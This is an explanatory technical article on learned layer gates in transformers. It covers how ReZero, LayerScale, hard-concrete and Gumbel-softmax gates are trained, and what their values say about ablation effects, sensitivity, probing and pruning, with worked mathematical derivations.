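# Learned layer gates as a measure of layer importance in transformers

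## What is a layer gate, and what can "important" mean for a layer?

A layer gate is a trainable number that scales what one layer of a transformer adds to the model's running representation of its input. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all large language models, and large ones have dozens of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower its training loss, also adjusts the gates. Researchers often treat the final gate values as importance scores, where a value close to 1 means the layer matters a lot and a value close to 0 means it hardly matters.

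Such scores can help people decide which layers to remove to make a model smaller, or which layers to train when adapting a model to a new task on a limited budget. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often use the word "importance" in both cases, although the layers that matter in each can be at opposite ends of the same network. We therefore need to specify which kind of importance we mean before asking whether a gate measures it.

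### The residual stream and the gated update

A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The layers then add to that vector one after another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

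Each layer has two branches. The attention branch carries information from other tokens' vectors into the current token's vector. The feed-forward branch, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each token's vector separately. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (Ikeda, Yano and colleagues, 2025) treats the LLaMA design as the de facto standard. In that design, a normalisation step rescales the vector before each branch, but the branch's output is added back without rescaling.

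The gate goes on that addition:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + g^{(l)}\, f^{(l)}\big(h^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the residual stream that enters layer $l$, $f^{(l)}(h^{(l)})$ is the vector that the layer computes from it, and $g^{(l)}$ is the gate. The equation describes the original model when $g^{(l)} = 1$. Setting $g^{(l)} = 0$ means the layer adds nothing to the stream, which is the same as zero ablation, where a component's output is replaced with zeros to find out what the model does without it.

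Some ablation experiments use this form. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates MLP branches and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention branch) with a multiplier of 0 or 1 on each component's output, and leaves the learned weights unchanged. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AG-REPA*, write the gated update for whole layers of an audio generator, again allowing only 0 and 1. A learned layer gate is the same multiplier, except that it can also take values in between, and gradient descent sets it instead of the experimenter. It makes sense to compare the gate and the ablation because they act on the same quantity.

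A gate can sit on a whole layer or on each branch, and the choice affects what its value means. For an input $h$, an ungated layer adds $a(h) + m(h + a(h))$ to the stream, where $a$ is attention and $m$ is the MLP, which works on the stream after attention has added to it. A layer gate of 0.5 halves this sum. Gates of 0.5 on both branches give $0.5\,a(h) + 0.5\,m(h + 0.5\,a(h))$ instead, because the attention gate also changes the MLP's input. The two set-ups give the same result when all the gates are 0 or all are 1, but generally differ in between.

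Turning down one layer's gate also changes what every later layer computes, because those layers take the altered stream as input. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* contrasts this with rescaling only a component's direct contribution to the model's output scores, which does not affect the later layers.

### Five questions under one name

Take a finished model, remove one layer's output and measure how much the loss rises. That rise is the layer's ablation effect. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write it as

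$$\Delta = \mathcal{P}(M^{\setminus A}) - \mathcal{P}(M)$$

where $M$ is the full model, $M^{\setminus A}$ is the same model with component $A$ ablated, and $\mathcal{P}$ is a performance measure such as expected loss. The definition leaves open what goes in the component's place. Zero ablation puts zeros there. Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a dataset. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the difference clear by splitting the output into an average part and a part that varies with the input: zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the part that varies. A gate at 0 therefore corresponds to zero ablation and not to mean ablation. A layer that adds much the same vector whatever the input could look vital under the one and idle under the other, which is one of several difficulties with ablation as a standard.

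Importance can also mean how much performance is lost when the model is trained again without the layer. This is called retrain-based ablation. The loss can be much smaller than when the layer is removed from a finished model, since training can shift the work to the remaining layers. Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, tried both kinds of ablation on translation models with six encoder and six decoder layers. In the finished model, they could zero three or four of the least important branches together without reducing quality, but zeroing more reduced it significantly. They then trained a new model from scratch without seven such branches. It scored 27.60 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human reference translations) on English–German, against 27.56 for the full model, and 40.40 on English–French, against 40.75.

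The gap between the two procedures can be far larger than that. Tian (2026) notes in *Beyond receptive fields* that researchers call both "ablation". In his convolutional networks, removing blocks from the trained model overstated their contribution, compared with retraining, by 8.3-fold on simulated genomes and 16.1-fold on real human ones. The cause was a normalisation step that pools statistics along the whole sequence. Transformers normalise token by token, so those figures do not apply to them, but the term "ablation" is ambiguous there too.

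Retraining experiments also make it hard to isolate the effect of removing a branch. Ikeda and colleagues trained language models from scratch without the feed-forward branch in some layers, but widened the remaining feed-forward branches to keep the parameter count constant. Models with these branches concentrated in the middle 70% of layers beat the standard design on several tasks. This is evidence about where feed-forward capacity helps most, which is close to, but not the same as, how much performance drops when a branch is removed.

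Sensitivity is how fast the loss changes when the layer's output or weights change slightly. With a gate in place, one measure of sensitivity is the slope of the loss in $g^{(l)}$ at $g^{(l)} = 1$, which can be computed without removing anything. Li and Janson object that gradient measures are local, so in a highly nonlinear model they can misrepresent a component's overall importance. Abbes and colleagues nevertheless found that the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's weights (an estimate of Fisher information) rose and fell with the ablation effect in the transformers they compared. In Wang and Tu's experiments, a related measure disagreed with ablation. Zeroing the lowest feed-forward branches of the decoder hurt translation, but moving those branches' weights a long way back towards their starting values did much less harm.

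Readability means that information is present at a layer. Researchers test it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from that layer's vectors. But the residual stream after layer 20, for example, still holds most of what the earlier layers added, so a probe can succeed at a layer that contributed nothing. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained probes for variables such as the current nesting depth in a string of brackets. He compared the layer where the probe did best with the layer where deleting the probe's direction from the vectors reduced the model's accuracy most. The probe's best layer was several layers higher in every pretrained model he studied, two of them small transformers.

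A layer may also matter because training it helps on a new task. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests this in two ways using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In the "omit" version, the experimenters fine-tune everything except one component and measure how much performance is lost. In the "keep" version, they fine-tune only that component and the MLPs and measure the gain over the base model. Some regions of the network produced a gain in the "keep" version, but omitting them reduced performance only a little. Training a layer can therefore be sufficient for a gain without being necessary for it, which suggests that several places can hold the same improvement.

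### How the answers come apart in one model

In the audio generator of Zhang and colleagues, layer 24 had the vectors most similar to those of Whisper, a speech recognition model (a cosine similarity of 0.323), so speech content was easiest to read there. But switching off layer 1 changed the model's output most, by a relative 0.167 on speech. Layer 24 was not among the top three layers on that measure, the third of which changed the output by 0.059. This measure is related to the ablation effect but differs from it, because an output can change without getting worse.

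The distinction mattered for training. In a second configuration of the model, the experimenters added an extra training signal to selected layers. A standard measure of error in generated speech fell by 8.7% when they chose the three most readable layers (22 to 24) and by 29.9% when they chose the three that had the largest effect when switched off (1, 2 and 7).

For language models, Abbes and colleagues compared the effect of removing each layer with the size of its weight updates during fine-tuning. Update size measures how much training changes a layer, but a large change doesn't necessarily help. In Qwen3-8B, removing the first layer did by far the most damage, while the largest updates were near the last layers. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), was negative in every transformer they tested up to 14 billion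 parameters and close to zero in two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion. In a model where the two rankings run in opposite directions, no single score per layer can rank the layers well by both measures.

### Observing a gate and setting it

Reading a trained gate value, such as 0.2, from a model file is an observation. "The model depends little on this layer" is a claim about what would happen without the layer, and the direct test is to set the gate to 0, run the model and measure the loss. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain the difference using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Its lowest rung covers questions of association (does A go with B?), and the next covers questions of intervention (does changing A change B?). Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher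 one.

Their running example is a model that refuses some requests. Even if the activations at one layer predict refusal accurately, an earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal. Further prediction couldn't rule that out, but altering the activations could. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts the general result that, for almost all causal models, observational data don't determine the results of interventions.

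There is good reason to expect some relation between gates and importance, because gradient descent adjusts each gate according to how small changes in it affect the loss. A gate's effect on the loss during training therefore helps determine its final value. But that value shows only where the gate stopped moving. Two gates could both stop at 0.5 even though zeroing one barely changes the loss and zeroing the other ruins the model.

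An intervention, too, tests only a claim about what it changed. When Jiang deleted the direction that a probe had found and then fitted a new probe to the altered vectors, the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case (1.000 before and after in one model, 0.987 and 0.988 in another). The information was also present in other directions, so the deletion could not show whether the model depended on it. Setting a layer gate to 0 has a well-defined target by comparison, because it removes what that layer adds to the stream and nothing that earlier layers added. It therefore directly tests the ablation effect, but it does not show how much retraining would recover, what a probe could read at that depth, or whether fine-tuning the layer would help.

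The question is when, if ever, the trained value of $g^{(l)}$ tracks any of the five measures of importance: the ablation effect, the loss that remains after retraining, the sensitivity to small changes, the readability of information, or the benefit of training the layer on a new task. A gate could track one of them well and be useless for another, so each measure needs its own comparison between the ranking of layers by gate value and the ranking from the matching experiment.

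## How are layer gates trained and turned into scores?

Researchers either train the gates and the weights together from the first step, or train only the gates on a finished model. Both procedures produce a number or a vector of numbers for each layer, but the results may not measure the same thing. The best-known gates trained together with the weights were designed to make very deep networks trainable, not to measure layer importance.

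### Gates trained together with the model

Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, removed the normalisation steps from a transformer and gave each layer one learned scalar, $\alpha$, which its attention and MLP branches share. Because $\alpha$ starts at 0, an untrained ReZero network passes its input through unchanged.

They explain the benefit with a toy network of $L$ layers, each a single neuron with the same weight $w$, whose output is

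$$x_L = (1 + \alpha w)^L x_0$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $w$ near 1, each layer doubles its input, so 64 layers multiply it by about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Gradient descent then needs a learning rate that shrinks exponentially with depth. With $\alpha = 0$, the output equals the input, and only $\alpha$ changes at the first step because the weights' gradient is multiplied by $\alpha$. Starting $\alpha$ at 0 cut the number of steps a 12-layer language model needed to reach a fixed loss from 13,690 to 8,800. The same model needed 14,506 steps with $\alpha$ starting at 1, and a 64-layer version with that starting value diverged.

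Bachlechner and colleagues also found that the absolute value of the learned gate, $|\alpha|$, rose quickly to a peak in each layer and then decayed slowly. The higher layers peaked first, but all layers ended with similar values. The final average was 0.0898 in the 12-layer model and 0.0185 in the 64-layer one, roughly $1/L$ in both cases. When a 12-layer model started with $\alpha = 1$, the values fell for about 50 steps and then followed much the same course.

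Bachlechner and colleagues suggest viewing $|\alpha|$ as the amount that each layer contributes to the network's overall signal, but they don't report removing layers to check this. Values from different models aren't comparable, because an $|\alpha|$ of 0.05 would be low in the 12-layer model and high in the 64-layer one, which was also narrower. Within a model, the higher layers had the largest values early in training, but by the end the layers differed little.

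LayerScale came a year later, from image classification. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, found that ReZero did not converge on their models until they restored normalisation and a gradual warm-up of the learning rate. They then replaced the single scalar with one coefficient per channel, meaning one for each coordinate of the branch's output vector:

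$$x' = x + \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_d)\, f(x)$$

All the coefficients start at the same small value: 0.1 for networks of up to 18 layers, $10^{-5}$ for 24 layers and $10^{-6}$ for deeper networks. The small values are again meant to make the network start close to one that leaves its input unchanged, and to let the layers come in gradually. Touvron and colleagues note that the coefficients don't expand what the network can represent, since one can multiply them into the weight matrix just before them.

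To test whether the final values matter or only the process of learning them, the researchers took the coefficients from a trained LayerScale model, fixed them, and trained a new network around them. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on ImageNet, a standard image classification test. The last row is the same architecture without any scales.

| Number of layers | 12 | 18 | 24 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
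| Scales learned during training | 80.5 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 82.9 |
| Scales fixed at previously learned values | 80.6 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| No scales | 79.9 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 81.9 |

In the shallower networks, the fixed scales worked about as well as scales learned afresh. In the deeper networks most of the gain disappeared, and at 36 layers the fixed scales did slightly worse than no scales. Touvron and colleagues conclude that the way the scales change during training helps the deepest models. The results also show that good final scales don't reliably carry over from one training run to the next, as one might hope if they described how much each depth matters in general. The final scales could still be related to importance, because the new network learned new weights and might have needed different scales.

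A learned scale can also multiply the residual stream instead of the branch, as in $x' = \lambda \odot x + f(x)$. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (Yu, Si and colleagues, 2022) compared this version with LayerScale and found that scaling the stream worked best in its image models. Such a coefficient isn't a score for its own layer, because a small value at layer 20 would shrink everything that layers 1 to 19 had added to the stream.

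Neither ReZero nor LayerScale is part of the usual language model today. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained 20 variants of a LLaMA-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, all under one recipe. The LayerScale variant averaged 0.4738 over twelve benchmarks, against 0.4829 for the unmodified model. That gap is more than four times the standard deviation between the baseline's training runs. None of the four residual connection changes they tried beat the baseline. They ran LayerScale once and didn't tune the recipe for it, so a tuned version might do better, but these results give developers little reason to add it.

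The learned scale in current models is a vector inside each normalisation step, as *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) describes. In the LLaMA design, this vector rescales a branch's input, not its output, so it is not a layer gate. Some recent designs also include fixed scales. *Loop-$\mu$P* (2026) covers models that run the same layers several times, and multiplies every branch by a power of the number of passes. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) multiplies the residual stream by the total number of branches. These constants are the same at every layer, so they can't rank layers.

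*LoopTitan* (2026) proves that multiplying a branch by a fixed $a$ gives the same network after every update as leaving the branch unscaled but multiplying the starting value and learning rate of its last weight matrix by $a$ and dividing that matrix's weight decay by $a$. The result requires that no bias or normalisation follows the matrix and that training does not clip the size of the gradient. Under those conditions, a fixed scale is an optimiser setting. The proof doesn't directly cover a learned scale, which changes during training, but it fits with Touvron and colleagues' view that LayerScale helps mostly through optimisation.

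### Training only the gates of a frozen model

Researchers usually have to add gates to an existing language model after training. They freeze the model's weights, and at each step they run a batch of text through the gated model, compute a loss, and update the gates. A 32-layer model has 32 trainable numbers with one gate per layer, or 64 with a gate on each branch.

*MaskLLM* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete example for models with up to 15 billion parameters. Its gates choose which two weights to keep in every group of four, but the same procedure can be applied to layers. *TinyFusion* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses gates on whole layers, in transformers that generate images. It doesn't strictly freeze the weights, because it trains a small LoRA update alongside the gates. Anyone training layer gates has to make the following choices.

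Training gates starts with choosing the data and the loss. Gates trained on computer code may favour different layers from gates trained on news, so the scores apply to the kind of text used in training. The usual loss is the one from pretraining, the error in predicting the next token, and Fang and colleagues' *MaskLLM* uses it. The loss could also penalise any departure from the original model's predictions. The scores then show which layers change the output, even if the change does no harm.

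The gate's form determines the values it can take. An unbounded gate can exceed 1, which amplifies the layer's output, or go below 0, which subtracts that output from the residual stream. A sigmoid gate, $g = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, stays between 0 and 1 without reaching either. Its slope with respect to the trainable parameter $\theta$ is $g(1-g)$, which is 0.25 at $g = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $g = 0.99$, so a gate near 0 or 1 changes slowly. A softmax over the layers makes the gates add up to a constant, so one gate can rise only if others fall, and each value describes a layer's share relative to the other layers.

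A frozen model's weights were trained with every layer fully on, so the natural starting value for its gates is $g = 1$, unlike in ReZero. A sigmoid gate can start close to that (for example, $\theta = 2.94$ gives $g = 0.95$). A plain softmax over 32 layers would start every gate at about 0.03 and break the model, so the experimenter has to multiply the gates by 32.

Training also needs some pressure to switch layers off. Pretraining tuned the weights with all the gates at 1, so the gates would otherwise tend to stay near 1. One option is to add a sparsity penalty, such as $\lambda \sum_l |g^{(l)}|$, to the loss and try several values of $\lambda$ until roughly the right number of layers remains. The other is to fix the number in advance, as in Fang and colleagues' *TinyFusion*, which splits the network into blocks and keeps a set number of layers in each. Other loss terms can also affect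 what is kept. For example, *MaskLLM* adds a term favoring masks that keep large weights, so its masks don't depend on prediction error alone.

The learning rate and the length of the run limit how far a gate can move. If the sigmoid gate starts at 0.95 and the optimiser changes $\theta$ by at most about 0.01 per step, the gate can't be lower than about 0.87 after 100 steps, even if the layer is useless. But Bachlechner and colleagues found that training one of their image models easily diverged unless the gates had a small, constant learning rate. *MaskLLM* stops after 2,000 steps and *TinyFusion* after one pass through the training data. Because the order of ReZero's gates changed during training, a better rule for scoring would be to stop once the ranking of the layers has settled, and to check that it has on text the gates have not seen.

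In *TinyFusion*, Fang and colleagues train a LoRA update alongside the gates because they want the layers that give the best model after fine-tuning. The gate scores are therefore closer to retrain-based ablation than to the ablation effect in the finished model. After training, they discard the update, keep the layers with the highest probability and fine-tune the smaller model in the ordinary way.

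### Training a switch that has no gradient

People who want to remove layers would like gates that are exactly 0 or 1. The output of such a gate changes only at the parameter value where it flips, so the gradient is zero everywhere else and gradient descent can't train the gate. The standard solution is to make the gate random. If the gate is on with probability $\pi$, and $\mathcal{L}(1)$ and $\mathcal{L}(0)$ are the losses with the layer on and off, then the expected loss is $\pi \mathcal{L}(1) + (1-\pi)\mathcal{L}(0)$. This is smooth in $\pi$, and its slope is $\mathcal{L}(1) - \mathcal{L}(0)$, the negative of the ablation effect.

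With 28 gates, however, the exact slope is an average over all the on-off settings of the other 27, some 134 million of them. Practical methods therefore sample settings and estimate the slope. The simplest is the straight-through estimator, which uses the hard 0 or 1 when running the model but computes the gradient as if the switch were a smooth function. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, object that this biases the gradient. Their own method, the hard-concrete gate, draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

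$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log \alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma)\big)$$

Here $\log\alpha$ is the trainable parameter (a different $\alpha$ from ReZero's), and $\beta$ is a temperature that controls how strongly $s$ clusters near 0 and 1. Because $s$ never reaches exactly 0 or 1, the second formula stretches its range to run from $\gamma$, slightly below 0, to $\zeta$, slightly above 1, and then clips the result to $[0, 1]$. In an example from the paper, $\gamma = -0.1$, $\zeta = 1.1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\log\alpha = 0$. A draw of $u = 0.5$ gives a gate of 0.5, while $u = 0.9$ gives exactly 1 and $u = 0.1$ gives exactly 0. Between 0 and 1 the gate varies continuously, so gradients reach $\log\alpha$.

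The penalty is the expected number of gates that are not 0, which has a closed form:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\alpha_j - \beta \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

The L0 penalty depends only on whether a gate is on, while an absolute-value penalty also shrinks the gates that stay on. When one gate controls a group of weights, Louizos and colleagues multiply its penalty by the number of weights in the group. Applying this rule to branches gives an MLP with twice as many weights as the attention branch twice the penalty, and the MLP's gate can end up lower for that reason alone.

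Gumbel-softmax sampling handles a choice among several options. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start with a probability $\pi_i$ for each option, add random noise $n_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$ to its logarithm, and compute

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + n_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + n_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Picking the option with the largest noisy value would sample exactly from the probabilities. The formula replaces that hard choice with weights that add up to 1. With two options, "keep" and "drop", the weight on "keep" has the same form as the $s$ in the hard-concrete gate.

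Suppose we want to keep two of three layers. We can drop layer 3, layer 2 or layer 1, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let the noise for these options be 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3. At temperature $\tau = 1$, the options' weights are 0.39, 0.52 and 0.09. The gate on each layer is the total weight of the options that keep it, which is 0.91 for layer 1, 0.48 for layer 2 and 0.61 for layer 3. At $\tau = 0.1$, the weights are 0.05, 0.95 and almost 0, so the model runs nearly as if layer 2 were gone.

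A low temperature makes the gates nearly fully on or off but makes the gradients noisy, while a high temperature gives softer gates and less noisy gradients. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it during training. They also tested a straight-through version, which makes a hard choice when running the model and uses the soft weights for the gradient. It did worse than the soft version in all four of their comparisons, which used small image models. *TinyFusion* still uses the straight-through version, so each training step runs a network with layers missing. A missing layer still receives a gradient, so it can return if fine-tuning makes it useful.

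### Reading off a score

A trained gate can produce several different scores. The ReZero paper takes the absolute value, since a gate of −0.3 changes the residual stream as much as one of 0.3. LayerScale gives each layer a vector of gates, which is usually averaged to get one number. The size of the layer's output matters too, because a small gate on a large output can add more to the stream than a large gate on a small one. Suppose three layers have two channels each, and the output before gating has the same typical size in both channels.

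| Layer | Gates | Average gate | Average absolute gate | Output size | Absolute gate × output size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The average gate ranks the layers C, B, A. The average absolute gate ranks them A, C, B, and the product ranks them B, A, C. Each score puts a different layer first, although the model is the same.

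Touvron and colleagues also divided the size of each branch's output by the size of the stream it joins. With LayerScale, this ratio averaged about 20% and varied less between layers than without it. Dividing can change the order of the layers again. If the stream has size 8 at layer A and 40 at layer B, A's output is 20% of the stream and B's is 10%. Some scores use the output size without any gate. *CausalGate* (2026), which ranks attention and MLP branches for pruning, includes one such score, which averages the size of each branch's output over tokens.

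Gates that depend on the input also need to be averaged over tokens. A layer whose gate is 1 on a tenth of the tokens and 0 on the rest has the same average, 0.1, as a layer whose gate is always 0.1. But removing the first layer might ruin the model on a few inputs that matter, while the second makes a small contribution everywhere.

On-off gates raise a similar problem. For a hard-concrete gate, one could report $\log\alpha$, the probability that the gate isn't 0, or the final value that Louizos and colleagues use after training, which is the formula for $z$ with the noise removed and $\beta$ set to 1. With their example settings, layers with $\log\alpha$ of 3 and 5 both get a final gate of exactly 1, so the final value doesn't distinguish them, although $\log\alpha$ does. A layer whose final gate has only just reached 0 was still at least partly on in about 23% of the gate values sampled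 during training.

When gates choose among whole sets of layers, individual layers may not get scores. Suppose the gates must keep two of four layers, and training ends with probabilities of 0.4 for layers 1 and 2, 0.3 for layers 1 and 3, and 0.3 for layers 3 and 4. The most probable pair is layers 1 and 2. But adding up the probabilities for each layer gives 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, so the two highest totals belong to layers 1 and 3. *TinyFusion* and *MaskLLM* both keep the most probable option, which is a sensible way to choose a set but doesn't rank the layers.

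### Is it worth training gates?

There is little reason to train gates just to find out how much the loss rises without each layer. Measuring this directly in a 32-layer model takes 32 evaluations, each with one layer removed, plus one of the full model. At 50 batches per evaluation, that is 1,650 forward passes. Training gates for 2,000 steps takes 2,000 forward passes and 2,000 backward passes. It also requires all the choices above, and someone would still have to establish how the resulting scores relate to the effect of removing a layer.

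Gates are more useful when several layers must be removed at once. Fang and colleagues note in *TinyFusion* that there are 40,116,600 ways to keep 14 layers out of 28, which would take about 15 months to try at one second per evaluation. We also can't simply add up the effects of single removals. If two layers do the same job, removing either one may barely affect performance, while removing both may ruin it. Wang and Tu saw a milder version of this in their translation models. Sampled gates regularly switch off several layers in the same training step, so training can pick up these combined effects. A soft gate trained without sampling lacks this advantage because it may never get close to switching layers off.

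Gate training doesn't search all 40 million subsets either. If *TinyFusion*'s scheme keeps two layers in every block of four, it allows 279,936 subsets, fewer than 1% of the total, and can never remove three neighbouring layers from the same block. An alternative that takes little compute is to remove the least harmful layer, measure the remaining layers again and repeat. Going from 28 layers to 14 this way takes 301 evaluations. This method can miss good combinations, but gates should at least beat it before anyone credits them with finding better ones.

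Gates compare more favourably when the aim is a good model after fine-tuning, because each evaluation then requires its own training run. Fang and colleagues pruned an image generator at random 100,000 times and found that methods that kept the loss low immediately after pruning often gave disappointing models after fine-tuning. With their LoRA update, they can estimate in one run how well many different subsets would recover. Good performance from the resulting models does not show that the gates score layers correctly, because a layer can belong to the best set of 14 and be missing from the best set of 15. This can happen when the larger set has room for two layers that only work well together.

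## What does the value of a trained gate measure mathematically?

A gate stops moving where the pressures on it balance, so the meaning of its final value depends on those pressures. We can work out much of this mathematically. The four results below are derived from the gated update, not found by experiment, and each holds only under its stated assumptions. Some have published counterparts in research on pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, though mostly for parts smaller than a layer.

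### Derivation 1: the ablation effect is an area

Let $L(g)$ be the average loss when one layer's gate is $g$ and all the other gates are 1. If the loss changes smoothly with the gate, then the ablation effect is

$$\Delta = L(0) - L(1) = -\int_0^1 \frac{dL}{dg}\, dg$$

Imagine plotting $-dL/dg$, the rate at which the loss rises as we turn the layer down, against $g$. The ablation effect is the area under that curve between 0 and 1. The gradient at $g = 1$ gives only the height of the curve at its right-hand edge. Using that height as an estimate of the area amounts to assuming that the curve is flat. A second-order estimate also uses the curvature of the loss at $g = 1$, and treats the curve as a straight sloping line:

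$$\Delta \approx -L'(1) + \tfrac{1}{2} L''(1)$$

Michael Mozer proposed the first-order estimate in 1988, according to *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019). He added gates to a network, set them to 1, and used the average negative gradient, $-L'(1)$, as a measure of importance.

The height of the gradient curve at a gate value of 1 can be almost useless for estimating the area under the curve. Molchanov and colleagues put gates on individual filters of an image network and compared the squared gradient at each gate with the measured effect of removing the filter. In the first convolution of each block, the rank correlation was 0.955 when the gate came after batch normalisation and 0.275 when it came before. The area formula suggests why. Batch normalisation divides each channel by its own spread over the batch, so halving a channel before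 this step doesn't change the output. The loss stays level as the gate falls from 1 almost to 0, then jumps at 0, where there is nothing left to rescale. The gradient at 1 is therefore zero even if removing the filter would greatly increase the loss.

LLaMA adds a branch's output to the residual stream without normalising it first, so a gate on that output doesn't have this problem. In a transformer that does normalise the output first, the gate has to go after the normalisation.

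### Derivation 2: in a converged model, every gate is already at rest

In the LLaMA design, each branch ends in a weight matrix $W$ that multiplies some internal vector $z$, so a gated branch adds $gWz$ to the stream. The loss depends on $g$ and $W$ only through their product. At $g = 1$, the chain rule then gives

$$\frac{dL}{dg} = \left\langle W, \frac{dL}{dW} \right\rangle = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, \frac{dL}{dW_{ij}}$$

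We get the gate's gradient by multiplying each weight by its own gradient and adding up the results. The 2019 paper by Molchanov and colleagues has the same identity for a gate that follows a single neuron.

If training has converged without weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), the average gradient of every weight over the training distribution is zero, and so is that of every gate. This holds whether removing the gate's layer would ruin the model or change nothing. Gates added to such a model at a value of 1 and trained on more of the same text will therefore stay near 1, and their values won't show how important the layers are. Any differences between the gates must come from something else, such as a sparsity penalty, a different task, weight decay or unfinished training.

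The result holds only if $W$ was trained on the same data and loss as the gates, and if training converged. Developers usually stop training large language models before convergence, so in practice the gradients will be small rather than zero. If a single number scales both branches, as in ReZero, the gradient is the sum of two inner products like the one above and is again zero. But rescaling the two matrices can't reproduce the effect of a gate on the layer's total output, so the gradient of that gate at 1 need not be zero.

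Weight decay changes the result. If the model was trained on $L + \frac{m}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2$, convergence means that the gradient of $L$ exactly offsets the pull of the penalty, so $dL/dW = -mW$. Substituting this into the identity gives

$$\frac{dL}{dg} = -m \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The gradient is negative, so raising the gate above 1 lowers the loss. Weight decay has kept the matrix slightly smaller than the size that would minimise the loss alone, and a gate without weight decay compensates by growing. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, applies the decay in a separate step, which changes the size of this gradient but should not change its sign.

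How far the gate rises depends on the curvature. If the layers don't interact, a second-order estimate puts the new resting point at $1 + m\lVert W \rVert^2 / L''(1)$. Suppose two layers have $m\lVert W \rVert^2 = 0.1$, one with a curvature of 1 and the other with 0.5. Their gates settle at 1.1 and 1.2. Their estimated ablation effects are 0.6 and 0.35, so the layer with the smaller effect gets the larger gate. Sigmoid gates would hide this drift because both would approach their upper limit of 1.

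On a new task, the weights are no longer at a minimum, so the gates' gradients can be nonzero. A positive gradient at $g = 1$ means that turning the branch down slightly would reduce the new loss, and a negative one means that turning it up would. But this gradient measures only the effect of scaling all the weights of $W$ by the same factor. Suppose $W$ has two entries, 3 and 4, and their gradients on the new task are 4 and −3. The gate's gradient is the inner product of the weights and their gradients, $12 - 12 = 0$, so the gate doesn't move, although the weight gradients are large and fine-tuning would change both weights. A gate that stays at 1 on a new task therefore doesn't show that training the layer would be useless.

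### Derivation 3: the spread of the gradient survives when its average vanishes

The loss gradient for a gate is an average over examples. Suppose slightly turning down layer A raises the loss at a rate of 0.4 on half of the examples and lowers it at the same rate on the other half. For layer B, the pattern is the same but the rate is 0.05. Both average gradients are zero, and a trained gate would stay at 1 in both cases. Averaging the absolute gradients instead distinguishes the layers, giving 0.4 for A and 0.05 for B.

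Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) built their score for attention heads this way in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

Here $\xi_h$ is a gate on head $h$, held at 1. They call the absolute value crucial because, without it, large positive and negative contributions from different examples would cancel. Derivation 2 shows that in a converged model trained without weight decay, these contributions cancel completely.

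Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) made much the same point about image networks in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. After enough training, the first-order term averages zero but still varies. If its values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about $0.8\sigma$, so the ranking is the same whether one averages absolute or squared gradients. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) square the gradients. They report that summing weight times gradient over a large set of parameters before squaring gives very low correlation with measured importance, because the average gradient tends to zero. A whole branch has very many parameters, so for layer gates it is especially important to take absolute values or squares before averaging over examples.

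The spread still differs from the ablation effect. To first order, removing layer A raises the loss on half of the examples and lowers it equally on the rest, so the average loss does not change. Molchanov and colleagues distinguish the signed change in loss from the absolute change, and in their experiments pruning by the absolute change produced more accurate networks. That is a good reason to prune by the absolute change, but it is different from the rise in average loss.

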